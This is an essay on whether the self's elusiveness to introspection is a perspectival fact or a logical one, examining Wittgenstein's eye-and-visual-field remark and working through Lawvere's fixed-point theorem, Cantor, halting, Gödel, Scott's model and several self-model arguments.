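# Is the Elusiveness of the Knowing Subject a Logical Result or a Fact of Perspective?

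## The eye, the visual field and the two readings

In the philosophy of mind, the elusiveness of the self is the claim that a person who looks inward finds thoughts, sensations and moods, but never the one who has them. David Hume gave the best-known statement of it in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that whenever he looked for himself he stumbled on "some particular perception or other" and nothing else. Sartre made a similar claim, and Buddhist texts contain something close to it. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave one of the shortest versions, comparing the subject of knowledge to an eye that does not appear in its own visual field.

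Philosophers who accept the claim disagree about what explains it. Some think it is a theorem, and point to the diagonal arguments of mathematical logic. These include Cantor's proof that no list contains all the real numbers and Gödel's proof of incompleteness. William Lawvere brought these arguments under a single fixed-point theorem in 1969. Other philosophers think the claim describes an ordinary fact of perspective, like a camera's absence from its own photographs (mirrors aside), which does not make the camera unknowable.

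Howell's *Subjectivity and the Elusiveness of the Self* (2010) carefully words what it calls the elusiveness thesis: "from the first-person perspective one's self is particularly unavailable to one's own awareness." "Particularly" means that the self must be less available than other things. If someone defines awareness so strictly that nobody is ever aware of a table, then nobody is aware of a self either, but the thesis fails because the self is no less available than the table. By the first-person perspective, Howell means the view that a person can take of herself and nobody else can take of her, so looking in a mirror, viewing a brain scan or putting a finger on her nose does not count.

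That restriction answers an obvious objection that Howell raises himself. Other people are aware of me all the time, so how could I be the one person who can't be? The thesis doesn't deny that others are aware of me, or that I can learn about myself in the ways they do. Howell thinks the best candidates for selves are brains, and a brain can be studied like any other organ. One can therefore hold the thesis without believing that anything about the subject is beyond the reach of science.

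### Wittgenstein's remark

Wittgenstein's comparison comes from the *Tractatus*, a short book of numbered remarks on language, logic and the world, first published in 1921. In remark 5.632, he places the subject outside the world, as its limit. In 5.633, he asks where in the world anyone could notice a metaphysical subject, and imagines the reply that the case is just like that of the eye and the field of sight. He answers, "But you do not really see the eye" (*Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, Wittgenstein Project, English text), and adds that nothing in the field of sight lets us conclude "that it is seen from an eye".

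The drawing at 5.6331 shows an egg-shaped outline with an eye at the narrow end, and Wittgenstein comments that the field of sight does *not* have a form like this. The standard printed version puts the eye inside the outline. Bazzocchi (2014), in *A Significant ‘False Perception’ of Wittgenstein’s Draft on Mind’s Eye*, considers this a mistake and holds that the original drafts show the ordinary way of picturing a visual field, which Wittgenstein meant to criticise. The dispute matters little here because, as Voltolini (2022) argues in *The Eye and the Visual Field*, the sketch is wrong wherever the eye sits, since it treats the eye as one more visible thing and gives the field an edge. The sketch is a side view of somebody looking, which the person looking never has.

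An earlier, more hesitant version of the remark appears in Wittgenstein's wartime notebooks, published by the Wittgenstein Project as *Tagebücher 1914–1916*. On 4 August 1916 he wrote only that he *believed* nothing in the visual field points to an eye. On 20 October he noted a complication that this part of the *Tractatus* leaves out. He is always at some definite point of his visual space, he wrote, so the space has a form of sorts, but he still does not see the subject.

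That entry helps with a small puzzle of translation. The early English version has the field seen "from" an eye and the later one has it seen "by" an eye, and the German *von* allows both. "From" is easier to justify than "by". Railway lines converge and near things hide far ones, so a geometer could work out the point from which the scene appears. But the geometer could not tell what occupies that point, since a pinhole in a box at the same spot would produce the same perspective.

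Biggs (1992), in *Continuity and Discontinuity in Visual Experience*, sets out the comparison as a four-term analogy in which the metaphysical self stands to the world as the eye stands to the visual field. He adds that nobody can verify whether the two relations match, and that the analogy gives little independent support to the conclusion it illustrates. Anyone who models the knowing subject on the eye still has to argue that the comparison fits.

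### Three claims

Readers can easily find more than one claim in this comparison, and arguments about elusiveness often go wrong by proving one claim and concluding another.

One claim about perception is that the subject is not among the things it perceives. The physicist Ernst Mach drew what amounts to an illustration of this. *Eye See* recounts that a colleague challenged him to depict the contemplation of the self as "I", and he drew what he saw of himself when he squinted with one eye. The drawing shows much of his body, but not the eye he was looking with.

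A further claim is that nothing the subject perceives entitles it to conclude that a subject perceives it. This goes beyond saying that the subject is not perceived, since many unseen things are easy to infer. A woman reading in an armchair cannot see the lamp behind her, but she can infer from the shadow of her head on the page that it is there and roughly where. *Self-awareness and the elusive subject* (Howell, 2023) begins from the fact that people are certain a subject of experience exists although it eludes them. That combination makes sense only if failing to perceive something is different from having no grounds to believe in it.

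For the literal eye, Wittgenstein's claim about inference is true only in a narrow sense. The visual field goes dark at every blink, and specks drift across it when a person looks at a bright sky. Someone who knows that the specks are shadows of debris inside the eyeball can infer an eye from what she sees. But that knowledge comes from anatomy, which people learned by examining other eyes, and she could not infer an eye from the specks without it. The claim is true if it concerns the visual field considered without any scientific knowledge, but false if it concerns everything a person could work out with her eyes open.

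A further claim, which 5.633 does not contain, is that no subject can represent itself *fully*. If we call a part or state of a system that represents that same system a self-model, the claim is that every self-model leaves something out. A theorem might establish this, which is why the diagonal arguments seem relevant, but it would not show that a subject cannot perceive itself. A walker sees a mountain without seeing its far side or counting its stones. If partial representation is enough for perceiving a mountain, a proof that self-models are always partial would not make the self any less perceivable than the mountain. Nor does full representation require perception, since an anatomist may own a perfect drawing of an eye that she has never seen directly.

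Howell's "particularly" is a problem here too. A system with too little memory to hold a complete model of itself also has too little to hold a complete model of a neighbour of the same size, yet nobody calls the neighbour elusive. Anyone who argues from incomplete self-models has to identify something that is missing in one's own case but not in the neighbour's.

### The logical and the perspectival reading

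On the logical reading, elusiveness follows from the structure of self-representation alone, regardless of what the subject is made of. A brain and a computer program with that structure would both face the problem, however cleverly they were built. On the perspectival reading, elusiveness follows from occupying a point of view and does not limit what anyone can know about the subject. The two readings are often rivals, but the contrast between them is not one between necessity and contingency.

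A little geometry makes this plain. Shrink an eye to a single point o. It sees an object at a point p in a certain direction, and one gets that direction by taking the line from o to p and scaling it to length one:

d(p) = (p − o) / |p − o|

Let the field of sight be the set of all such directions. (A human eye takes in only some of them, but an ideal eye could take in all of them.) The formula assigns a direction to every point in space except the viewpoint itself, because at p = o it becomes zero divided by zero. The viewpoint therefore has no place in its own field of sight. This follows necessarily from the geometry, so a better lens would not change it.

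Yet this necessity does not depend on self-representation, since the eye in the formula neither represents a theory of itself nor applies anything to itself. Nor does it leave anyone ignorant of anything, because the missing point is visible from any other point q, in the direction (o − q) / |o − q|. The eye's absence from its own view is a strictly necessary fact that belongs entirely to the perspectival reading. Voltolini finds something similar in Wittgenstein, whom he interprets as treating the unseen eye as a geometrical, and therefore necessary, feature of the visual field. So showing that the subject *cannot* appear in its own view does not yet show that the reason is logical.

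The opposite mistake is to take any sound theorem about self-reference for a theorem about the subject. No village contains a man who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves, because he would contradict that description whether or not he shaved himself. This result is certain, and it depends on applying a rule to the person who follows it. But it only rules out anyone fitting the description, and has no bearing on where actual barbers are. A theorem about self-models could likewise be true but irrelevant to the subject, if what it proves missing is a mathematical object rather than the one who is looking.

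Both readings could therefore be right, about different things. One might hold that point of view explains why the self never turns up in introspection, and that logic sets some separate limit on what a system can compute about itself. Deciding this takes more than asking whether the self is elusive. It takes four more specific questions:

- What exactly is missing? It might be the subject itself, a fact about it, a complete description of it or a correct prediction of what it will do.
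- From what is it missing? A single momentary view is one thing, everything the subject could ever perceive or compute is another, and every possible description of the world is another again.
- Would a different design, or more memory, time or sensors, remove the gap?
- Can someone else supply what is missing?

If a redesign removes the gap and the system still represents itself as before, the gap did not follow from self-representation alone, and the logical reading is wrong about that case. If an outsider can supply what the system is missing, that is weaker evidence against the logical reading. A theorem may imply that a system cannot work out something about itself that any outsider can easily work out. The outsider's success therefore does not refute the theorem, but it does show that the missing item can be known.

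### An eye, a mirror and a friend

Suppose a woman sits facing a blank wall with one eye open, and a friend sits beside her. The woman sees the wall, her hands and the blurred edge of her nose, but she does not see her open eye from that chair at that moment.

A sharper retina would not help her see her own eye, but a mirror would. If the mirror hangs on a wall two metres away, the image of her eye appears four metres away, straight ahead. Voltolini describes a way to do this without a mirror, in which a head has a trunk that ends in a second eye, bent round to face the first. Each eye then sees the other. There is still no direction from either eye to its own position, as the formula requires, but the creature can see both eyes. The geometrical necessity therefore holds for a single viewpoint but not for a system with two.

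The friend can see the eye without any equipment. She reports that it is brown and slightly bloodshot, and a photograph would settle any doubts. If this were the whole problem, the perspectival reading would clearly be right.

Taken as a statement about eyeballs, Wittgenstein's "you do not really see the eye" is false, because you can see your own eyes in a mirror. His defenders can reply that the mirror shows the eye only as one more object in the field, not as what does the seeing. Wittgenstein considered the case himself some years later in the *Philosophical Remarks*, in a passage that Voltolini quotes. He supposes that his eyeball is fixed behind a window, that he can see it in a mirror, and that similar eyeballs hang on the trees outside. He asks how he could tell that he sees the world through the pupil of his own eyeball, and answers that he could tell in essentially the same way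 as he could tell that he sees it through the window, or through a hole in a board.

Presumably that means by trying it out, and the four questions now get different answers. He can now see in the glass what the eye looks like, but he doesn't know that *this* eyeball, among several that look alike, is the one he sees with. He can't learn this from a single view, but he can find out in a minute, without any new organ, by covering the pupils with his hand one after another until everything goes dark.

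It is now harder for someone else to help. A friend can correctly tell the hearer, "yours is the one behind the window", but this helps him only if he takes "yours" to mean *mine*. Such words express what philosophers call an indexical fact, which people state with "I", "here" or "now" and which depends on who speaks, where and when. Even if the friend describes every eyeball in the garden and says which nerve runs to which brain, the hearer must still work out which person in her description he is.

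How far this applies to the knowing subject depends on what the subject is. If Howell is right that the best candidates are brains, a scanner can show people the subject much as a mirror shows them their eyes, and a neurologist can observe it much as a friend can see their eyes. Wittgenstein, however, says in remark 5.641 that the philosophical "I" is the limit of the world, not the human being, the body, or the soul that psychology studies. Nothing could count as a mirror for that limit, but then anyone who says that the subject is missing needs to explain what a person would have found if it had been there.

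## Lawvere's fixed-point theorem step by step

A diagonal argument shows that something is missing by constructing it. Given any list of real numbers, Cantor's proof gives a rule for writing, digit by digit, a number not on the list. Defenders of the logical reading want something equally definite for the knowing subject, and the theorem they appeal to is short enough to go through in full.

The theorem comes from Lawvere's 1969 paper *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, which he reissued with a commentary (Lawvere, 2006). In the commentary, he recalled wanting to demystify Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, by deriving both from "some very simple algebra". He also complained that people were using Gödel's work to replace science with belief.

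### The theorem for sets

Let A be a set of any items, such as numbers, words or programs, and let B be a set of values, such as yes and no. A representation table is a function E that gives a value E(a, x) in B for every pair of items a and x in A. The same items label the rows and the columns, and row a contains what item a represents about each item x. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates Lawvere's result without category theory and gives an example in which the items are adjectives. The entry is yes if adjective a describes the word x, and no otherwise. The row for "polysyllabic" has a yes in its own column because the word is polysyllabic, while the row for "monosyllabic" has a no in its own column because that word is not monosyllabic.

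Each row is a function from items to values. A table is complete if every function from A to B appears as a row, which means that for every such function h there is an item a with E(a, x) = h(x) for all x. The diagonal consists of the entries E(a, a), whose row and column belong to the same item. A fixed point of a function g from values to values is a value that g leaves unchanged. A flip is a function from values to values that has no fixed point, such as the one that exchanges yes and no.

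Lawvere's theorem, for sets, is that if a table is complete, then every function g from B to B has a fixed point. Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, gives the proof in what amounts to four lines:

1. Read off the diagonal: d(x) = E(x, x).
2. Apply g to it: h(x) = g(d(x)) = g(E(x, x)).
3. The table is complete and h is a function from items to values, so h is some row. Call it row a. Then E(a, x) = h(x) for every x.
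4. "Every x" includes a itself. Put x = a, and E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)).

So g leaves the value E(a, a) unchanged, which completes the proof. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, observe that the crucial idea is to describe one function twice, once by its definition (line 2) and once by the row that represents it (line 3). Line 4 compares the two descriptions at the input a, where both use the value E(a, a).

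### A table with three items

Let the items be 0, 1 and 2, let the values be 0 and 1, and let the flip g exchange the two values.

| | column 0 | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| row 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| row 2 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The diagonal is 010, and flipping it gives 101. This differs from row 0 in column 0, where row 0 has a 0 and 101 has a 1. It also differs from row 1 in column 1 and from row 2 in column 2, so it matches none of the rows. We could have known this without checking, because flipping the diagonal changes one entry of every row.

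Counting would have been enough for a table this small. There are eight possible rows of three digits, each zero or one, and the table's three rows can include at most three of them. The diagonal also identifies a specific missing row, and it still works when there are infinitely many items.

Suppose we try to repair the table by adding 101 as a row. The new row needs an item to label it, and that item also needs a column, so the table grows to four by four. Say the old rows become 0110, 1101 and 0000. The new row begins with 101 and ends with an entry we can choose. If we choose 0, the new row is 1010 and the flipped diagonal is 1011. If we choose 1, the new row is 1011 and the flipped diagonal is 1010. Either way, the flipped diagonal matches the new row in the first three places and differs in the fourth. The table also leaves out more patterns than before, since its four rows omit twelve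 of the sixteen possible ones.

Only a pattern of values is missing here. Each of the three items has a row, a column, and even an entry about itself. Getting from a missing pattern to a missing *subject* would take a further argument.

Self-reference also plays a smaller part than it may seem to. Suppose three critics each give a thumbs up or down to the same three films. Take the first critic's verdict on the first film, the second critic's on the second and the third critic's on the third, and reverse all three. The new list differs from each critic's list in at least one verdict, even though the critics were reviewing films and not one another. Yanofsky proves the general version, which only requires enough columns to assign every row at least one of its own. He then asks whether self-reference plays a role, and leaves the question open. If the items in a table represent one another,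 there are always enough columns, because each item has both a row and a column. But the new row is missing from the table because it differs from every existing row in at least one entry, and this can also happen in a table that represents nothing about its own rows.

### From sets to categories

For sets, "every function" includes functions that nobody could compute or define. Usually only some functions are of interest, such as the computable or continuous ones. Such cases can be handled with a category, which consists of objects and arrows between them, where two arrows can be composed if the second starts where the first ends. Sets with all functions form a category, and so do sets with a suitable selection of functions.

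The theorem needs a category with finite products. This means it has an object A × B of pairs for any objects A and B, and an object 1 into which every object has exactly one arrow. In the category of sets, 1 is any set with a single element, so an arrow from 1 to A picks out an element of A. In any category, an arrow from 1 to A is called a point of A. An arrow Δ from A to A × A duplicates its input, sending x to (x, x).

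Lawvere's general term for completeness is weak point-surjectivity. An arrow E from A × A to B has this property if for every arrow h from A to B there is a point a such that, for every point x,

E ∘ ⟨a, x⟩ = h ∘ x

where ∘ means "after" and ⟨a, x⟩ is the pair of the two points. The theorem is that every arrow g from B to B then has a point b with g ∘ b = b. The proof is the old one in new notation. Let d = E ∘ Δ and h = g ∘ d, choose a point a that represents h, and let b = d ∘ a. Then

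b = E ∘ ⟨a, a⟩ = h ∘ a = g ∘ d ∘ a = g ∘ b.

Lawvere first stated the theorem for cartesian closed categories, which have products and also, for any A and B, an object made up of the arrows from A to B. He noticed at once that the proof does not need this object, and he also stated the version that assumes only products.

"Weak" means that a row only has to agree with h at points. In some categories, different functions can agree at every point. For example, Higuchi describes a set {∗, p, q} with a symmetry that swaps p and q, and admits only functions that respect the symmetry. The only point is ∗, because the swap must leave a point fixed. The function that sends everything to 0 therefore agrees at every point with the function that sends ∗ to 0 but p and q to 1.

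The agreement at points does have to be exact. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, a page in an online encyclopedia of category theory, gives an example in which the values are the positions on a circle. An infinite list of sequences of positions can come as close as you like to every possible sequence. For any sequence, any finite number of columns and any margin of error, some row is within that margin of the sequence in all of those columns. A quarter turn of the circle moves every position, so it is a flip, but there is no contradiction because the table is only nearly complete. This matters for models of a system that represents itself to within a small error, because the theorem excludes exact completeness but not approximation, however close.

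According to Roberts, in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, the proof needs less than Lawvere assumed. One of his examples admits only functions that never send infinitely many inputs to the same output. This rules out the function that takes a pair and returns its first member, since infinitely many pairs share a first member, so Lawvere's assumptions about products fail. But if F is any admissible table with numbers as values, the function that sends x to F(x, x) + 1 is still admissible and isn't a row of F.

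Roberts cannot drop the duplication of x, because the diagonal requires it. Duplication is not automatically available in every setting. He notes that in categorical quantum mechanics, requiring it for all objects is called "uniform cloning" and heavily constrains the structure.

Roberts also drops most of the completeness assumption. Yanofsky had already remarked that the proof uses only rows built from the diagonal, and Roberts reduces the requirement to one row, the one for g applied to the diagonal. A table may therefore lack nearly every row and still guarantee that g has a fixed point. Likewise, one can derive a contradiction from a flip without assuming a complete table, by showing that the flipped diagonal would have to be one of the rows.

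### What follows when there is a flip, and when there is none

By the theorem, if a table is complete, no admissible function on its values is a flip. Equivalently, if some admissible function on the values is a flip, no table with those values is complete. This second version is the familiar diagonal argument. Both versions are conditional, so neither establishes by itself whether a particular table is complete.

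For ordinary sets, any B with two different values, b₀ and b₁, has a flip. It sends b₀ to b₁ and everything else to b₀, so no value stays where it was. Higuchi concludes that a table of sets is complete exactly when A has at least one item and B has exactly one value, in which case every entry is the same and the table carries no information. This is why Abramsky and Zvesper say that the theorem must be read as an impossibility result for sets.

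This does not show that informative self-representation is never complete. Other categories have fewer functions to represent, and possibly no flips among them. But the absence of flips does not guarantee a complete table, so one still has to be constructed.

### A complete table with infinitely many values

Dana Scott, a logician who worked on the meaning of computer programs, did this around 1970. Plotkin explains the obstacle in *A Set-Theoretical Definition of Application*. If a set has at least two elements, there are more functions from the set to itself than there are elements, so the elements can't represent them all. One has to select some of the functions, and the selection can't contain both a flip f and the function g(x) = f(x(x)), because then g(g) = f(g(g)), which is impossible when f changes every element.

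In the model that Scott (1976), in *Data Types as Lattices*, works out, rows, columns and values are all the same things, namely sets of natural numbers. The trick is to let every number double as an instruction of the form "once the input contains all the numbers in u, output n", where u is a finite set. Higuchi spells out a coding. Let c(u) be the sum of 2^i for all i in u. The instruction then has the number

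κ(u, n) = (c(u) + n)(c(u) + n + 1)/2 + n.

"Always output 4" has an empty u, so c(u) = 0 and its number is 10 + 4 = 14. "Output 7 once the input contains 1 and 2" has c(u) = 2 + 4 = 6, so its number is 91 + 7 = 98. The set a = {14, 98} is a program with these two instructions. Applied to {1} it gives {4}, and applied to {1, 2, 5} it gives {4, 7}. We can also apply a to itself. It contains neither 1 nor 2, so the result is {4}, which is a's entry on the diagonal.

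The admissible functions are the continuous ones. A function on sets of numbers is continuous if a finite part of the input suffices for each number in the output, and adding to the input never removes a number from the output. Every continuous function f has a row in the table, given by the set of numbers κ(u, n) of all instructions for which n belongs to f(u). This set gives the same output as f for every input. The table is therefore complete, although it has infinitely many values, so every continuous function has a fixed point.

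Negation corresponds here to the complement, which sends a set to all the numbers outside it. The complement has no fixed point, because a number is in the output exactly when it is not in the input. But it isn't continuous, because adding a number to the input removes that number from the output. Scott says he had this advantage in mind when he chose the notion of continuity.

A milder negation is still admissible. Let {1} stand for yes and {0} for no. The instruction "output 1 once the input contains 0" has the number 4, and "output 0 once the input contains 1" has the number 3, so the program {3, 4} exchanges yes and no. It has two fixed points, the empty set and {0, 1}, and the diagonal argument against the table fails when it uses this negation. There is a program that takes any x, applies x to itself and exchanges yes and no in the result. When this program is applied to itself, the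 answer must be one of the two fixed points. If we build the program by the recipe above, the answer is the empty set, because an output of yes would need an earlier output of no, which would need a still earlier yes, and so on, with no first output.

The untyped lambda calculus, a minimal programming notation in which any function can take any function as its input, behaves in the same way. For any f, let w be the function with w(x) = f(x(x)). Then w(w) = f(w(w)), so w(w) is a fixed point of f. This is Lawvere's proof again, with w as the row and w(w) as the diagonal entry. If f is negation, a computer evaluating w(w) never finishes. Scott proves that his sets of numbers are a model of this calculus.

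Plotkin also tries a variant whose instructions may contain negative conditions, such as "output n if the input does *not* contain 3". Some set in this variant does compute the complement. By the theorem, no such system can both compute the complement and be complete, so completeness fails here. Specifically, no set computes "apply x to itself and take the complement".

### Why "undefined" helps and a third answer does not

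Scott reads the empty set as "undefined", but adding a third value to yes and no is not enough to escape the diagonal argument, as an old paradox shows. People sometimes respond to the liar ("this sentence is false") by calling it meaningless. That response fails for "this sentence is false or meaningless", because if the sentence is meaningless, then it is true. Yanofsky writes the corresponding function on three values, which sends true to false and sends both false and meaningless to true. The function changes every value, so it is a flip, and no table with these three values is complete if every function counts.

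"Undefined" must therefore differ from "meaningless" in what the admissible functions can do with it. We can order the values so that undefined comes below both yes and no, because it contains less information, and admit only functions that respect the order. This means that more information in the input may add information to the output but may not change any already there. If such a function sends undefined to yes, it must also send yes and no to yes, so yes is a fixed point. If it sends undefined to no, then no is a fixed point for the same reason. Otherwise it sends undefined to undefined, which is then a fixed point. Of the 27 functions on three values, 8 are flips, but none of the 11 that respect the order is a flip.

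This corresponds to the familiar fact that a program waiting for another program's answer gets no signal if the answer will never come. A timer doesn't change this, because "no answer after ten seconds" is a definite result that the first program can act on. A system that always answers by a deadline therefore has only ordinary values, so it can't use this escape, and its table must omit a row. Logicians can get a similar escape by leaving negation out of the language. Abramsky and Zvesper point out that in such positive logics every definable operator respects the order of the truth values, and that with suitable truth values each operator has a fixed point.

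### Cantor's theorem and the halting problem

Cantor's theorem is that no rule can assign subsets of A to the items of A in such a way that every subset gets an item. Suppose somebody proposes a rule q. The items of A label the rows and columns, and E(a, x) is 1 if x belongs to the set q(a) and 0 if it doesn't. The flip exchanges 0 and 1. The flipped diagonal has a 1 at x exactly when x does not belong to q(x), so it describes the set

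D = {x in A : x is not in q(x)}.

*Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) identifies the function in Lawvere's proof with this set. If D were q(a) for some a, then a would belong to D if and only if it did not.

The further premise is that D counts as a subset of A even if nobody has a method for finding its members. This holds in standard set theory, where any condition defines a subset of a given set. It does not apply when there is no given set to start from. Suppose the items are all sets, and E(a, x) is 1 when x is a member of a. The flipped diagonal then describes the sets that are not members of themselves. Assuming that these form a set leads to Russell's paradox, so the usual conclusion is that they do not.

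The halting problem is to find a program that can determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose each program has a number, and let H(e, x) be 1 if program e halts on input x and 0 if it runs forever. The flipped diagonal picks out the numbers of the programs that never halt on their own numbers, and the theorem implies that no program halts on exactly those inputs. So far this shows only that the table H is incomplete, not whether anyone can compute its entries.

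Alan Turing's conclusion requires another step. Suppose a program could compute H and always gave an answer. Then we could write a program p that takes a number n, computes H(n, n), halts if the result is 0 and loops forever if it is 1. Row p would be the flipped diagonal. When p runs on its own number, it halts if H(p, p) is 0, although 0 means that it doesn't halt. If H(p, p) is 1, it loops, although 1 means that it halts. Both cases are contradictions, so no program computes H.

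Besides the diagonal, this proof needs programs to have numbers that other programs can take as input. The programming language must also let us write p once we have a program for H, so it must allow programs that loop forever. In a language whose programs always halt, the halting problem is trivial because every entry of H is 1, and we can't write p.

But such languages also omit some functions. Higuchi proves that if a computable function F always gives an answer, its rows cannot include every computable yes/no function that always gives an answer, because 1 − F(n, n) would be one of those functions and cannot be a row.

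If we allow programs that sometimes fail to answer, the omission disappears. There is a universal program U that takes e and x and runs program e on input x, and every program has a row in its table. Some program, numbered k, computes the function 1 − U(n, n), so by the proof U(k, k) = 1 − U(k, k). No natural number satisfies this equation, but none has to, because program k never finishes when it runs on k. (Kleene's recursion theorem, which concerns programs that use their own code, depends on this partial kind of evaluation.) A universal program can therefore exist even though the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no program can decide in every case whether the universal program will finish.

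### What an application has to supply

Yanofsky sums up his examples by saying "there will be trouble when things deal with their own properties". This claim is stronger than the theorem supports. The word "polysyllabic" describes itself without trouble, and the program {14, 98} can be applied to itself without trouble. Trouble arises only if the flipped diagonal would have to be a row, which depends on the case.

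To apply the theorem to a new subject, one therefore has to say what the rows and columns are, explain what an entry means, list the possible values and produce a flip. Higuchi adds that the function obtained by flipping the diagonal must belong to the family that the table is supposed to represent. Cantor's case meets this condition easily because the family contains all subsets. Turing needed a programming language and the program p to meet it. In Scott's model the complement does not meet it, so the argument fails.

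The hardest part is justifying the claim that the table is complete, or at least that it would contain this particular row. It is easy to assume only the weaker claim that, for every column, some row has the correct value. The three-item table meets this weaker condition for the missing pattern 101, since row 1 has the 1 in column 0, row 2 has the 0 in column 1, and row 0 has the 1 in column 2. Yet no single row has all three values. A system that can answer every question about itself, but uses a different part for each answer, may be in the same position. Its abilities would not justify line 3 of the proof, which requires one row a to agree with h in every column, including column a.

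## Attempts to state the subject's elusiveness as a diagonal argument

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, suggested that once a system's ability to represent its own structure passes a critical point, the system can never represent itself totally. He based this on theorems by Gödel, Church, Turing and Tarski about what formal systems and computers cannot do, but claimed only that the theorems suggest it. To find out whether any of them proves it, or proves anything about the knowing subject, we have to build the representation table, choose how to flip its diagonal entries, and examine the missing row.

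### The limitative theorems

Gödel's theorem is the best case for Hofstadter, and Kauffman (2011), in *Categorical Pairs and the Indicative Shift*, presents it as a table. Each formula with one variable in a formal system gets a number. The entry in row n and column m is "true" if the system proves formula n of the number m, and "false" if the system refutes it. Negation flips the entries.

Suppose the system proved or refuted every such case. A search through its proofs would compute any entry, and a system that can express computations could express this search. It would therefore have a formula, numbered N, that holds of x exactly when formula x does not hold of x. Formula N would hold of N if and only if it did not. So a consistent system of this strength must leave some sentence neither proved nor refuted.

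Hofstadter is right that there is a critical point at which a formal system becomes strong enough to describe its own proofs and therefore becomes incomplete. Arithmetic without multiplication, for example, can prove or refute every sentence in its language, but it is too weak to describe its own proofs.

However, Gödel's proof depends on how well the system represents itself. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, and the system can check, for any two numbers, whether one codes a proof of the formula coded by the other. The system can describe its own rules in full, but there is a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel also traced the gap to truth rather than structure. In a remark quoted in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016), he wrote that nobody can give a "complete epistemological description" of a language in that same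 language, because it cannot define the truth of its own sentences.

Hofstadter's "totally" therefore has two meanings. He is right if a total representation has to settle every question the system can state about itself. But the theorems do not rule out a complete account of how the system is built, and Gödel's proof uses such an account.

The system also cannot settle the corresponding sentence about a duplicate with the same axioms and rules, because the duplicate leaves the same sentences unsettled. The gap therefore does not match Howell's thesis that the self is *particularly* unavailable, since the duplicate is just as unavailable to the system.

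### The cut between seer and seen

The English mathematician George Spencer-Brown instead remarked in *Laws of Form* (1969) that a world which sees itself must first cut itself into a part that sees and a part that is seen, and will therefore always partly elude itself.

Rickles makes a similar argument in *The ‘No-Jootsing Theorem’ and the Nature of Consciousness*. ("Jootsing" is Hofstadter's word for jumping out of the system.) Rickles argues that for a self's knowledge to know itself, it would have to become an object, and a subject would have to split off to know it. That subject would be unknown, and any attempt to know it would split off another. Rickles compares this to an eye that can observe itself only through images and reflections.

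Neither argument contains a diagonal, but we can give Rickles's argument one. We number acts of knowing 1, 2, 3 and so on, and make a table with a 1 in row m and column n if act m has act n as an object, and a 0 if it doesn't. Act 2 knows act 1, act 3 knows act 2, and so on. According to Rickles, no act has itself as an object, so the diagonal is all 0s. Flipping it gives a row of all 1s, which would belong to an act that knows every act, including itself. No row in the table is all 1s, so the table contains no act of total self-knowledge.

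This is valid, but the diagonal adds nothing to the argument. We began by putting a 0 in every self-entry, which assumes that no act of knowing knows itself, and that is close to what the argument should prove. The argument therefore depends on the reason for those 0s. Rickles's reason is that knowing is a relation, and that a relation involves "at a bare minimum twoness". But the same thing can fill both places of a relation, as when a man shaves himself or a number divides itself. Rickles considers such relations and replies that either a split occurs after all or the relation isn't one of knowing. Someone who thinks that a thought can be aware of itself has no reason to accept this.

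The table also shows that every act is eventually known by another, since column n has a 1 in row n + 1. Similarly, if the two parts of Spencer-Brown's world change places, each sees the other, so both have been seen after two looks. But no single look takes in everything, because it leaves out the part that is looking. This limit concerns a single view, so it fits the perspectival reading better than the logical one.

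### Svozil on expressing one's own properties

Svozil uses the diagonal explicitly, following Yanofsky. He takes a set S and a set P of what he calls properties, and assigns to each item a in S a function f(a) from S to P. The entry in row a and column x is the value that f(a) gives to x. The flip is a "diagonal-switch" δ, which changes every member of P, and the function

u(a) = δ([f(a)](a))

is not a row. Svozil concludes that a system with more than one property cannot express all of its properties from within.

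The word "properties" has two meanings here. The members of P are values, such as red and green, but the property the system fails to express is an assignment of a value to every item. Most such assignments are false.

Suppose a house has three rooms, painted red, red and green, and a card in each room lists a colour for all three. Svozil's theorem guarantees that some assignment of colours is on none of the cards, but not that the missing assignment is the *true* one. If a card reads "red, red, green", the house contains a correct description of its own colours, and the missing assignment is false.

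The true assignment would have to be missing if a painter went round afterwards and gave each room the colour that its own card does *not* give it. Every card would then be wrong about the room it hangs in. Turing's program p was like this painter, because it consulted the verdict on itself and did the opposite. A diagonal argument establishes ignorance of a fact only when something ties the fact to the flipped entries. (Svozil applies the same formula to measurement, with δ as the disturbance that measuring causes.)

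In the same paper, Svozil also proves that for any system that can carry out every computation, there is a number n₀ such that program n₀ outputs n₀ on every input. He counts this as a complete representation of the system within the system. He adds that it is "no entitlement to omniscience", since the halting problem still prevents the system from predicting everything it will do. So by his account, a system can contain a complete description of itself even though many functions on its own items have no row. This is a problem for any argument from the missing rows to Hofstadter's conclusion.

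### Spivack's parametric self-models

Nova Spivack, a technology entrepreneur, published the most sweeping version in 2026 as part of his own large research programme. According to Reflexive Reality's *Representational Incompleteness*, no "parametric self-model" can represent its own diagonal, whatever its size or power. A parametric self-model is a function s that takes two states of a system, a and a′, and returns a representation of how a′ looks from a. We can picture s as a table of representations with a row and a column for each state. Spivack's theorem is that, where f is a flip on the values, the function sending each a to f(s(a)(a)) is never a row of s.

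The theorem is correct, and its one-line proof is the diagonal argument from the previous section.

Spivack says that he has checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, and Reflexive Reality's *Table of Contents* lists a software archive for it. The entry in *Research Abstracts*, also from Reflexive Reality, describes only this archive, and the paper that the post refers readers to is about a broader theorem. The proof is so short that a machine check makes little difference. The check can confirm that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that a brain, a company or a neural network has a self-model of the kind defined, or that the self-model ought to contain the missing function.

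The post's subtitle, "Why No Self-Model Can Capture Its Own Diagonal", goes beyond the theorem, which is about the *flipped* diagonal. An ordinary diagonal can be a row of its table. For example, the table with rows 011, 010 and 000 has the diagonal 010, which is also its middle row. The universal program from the previous section also captures its own diagonal, because some program takes any number n and runs program n on n.

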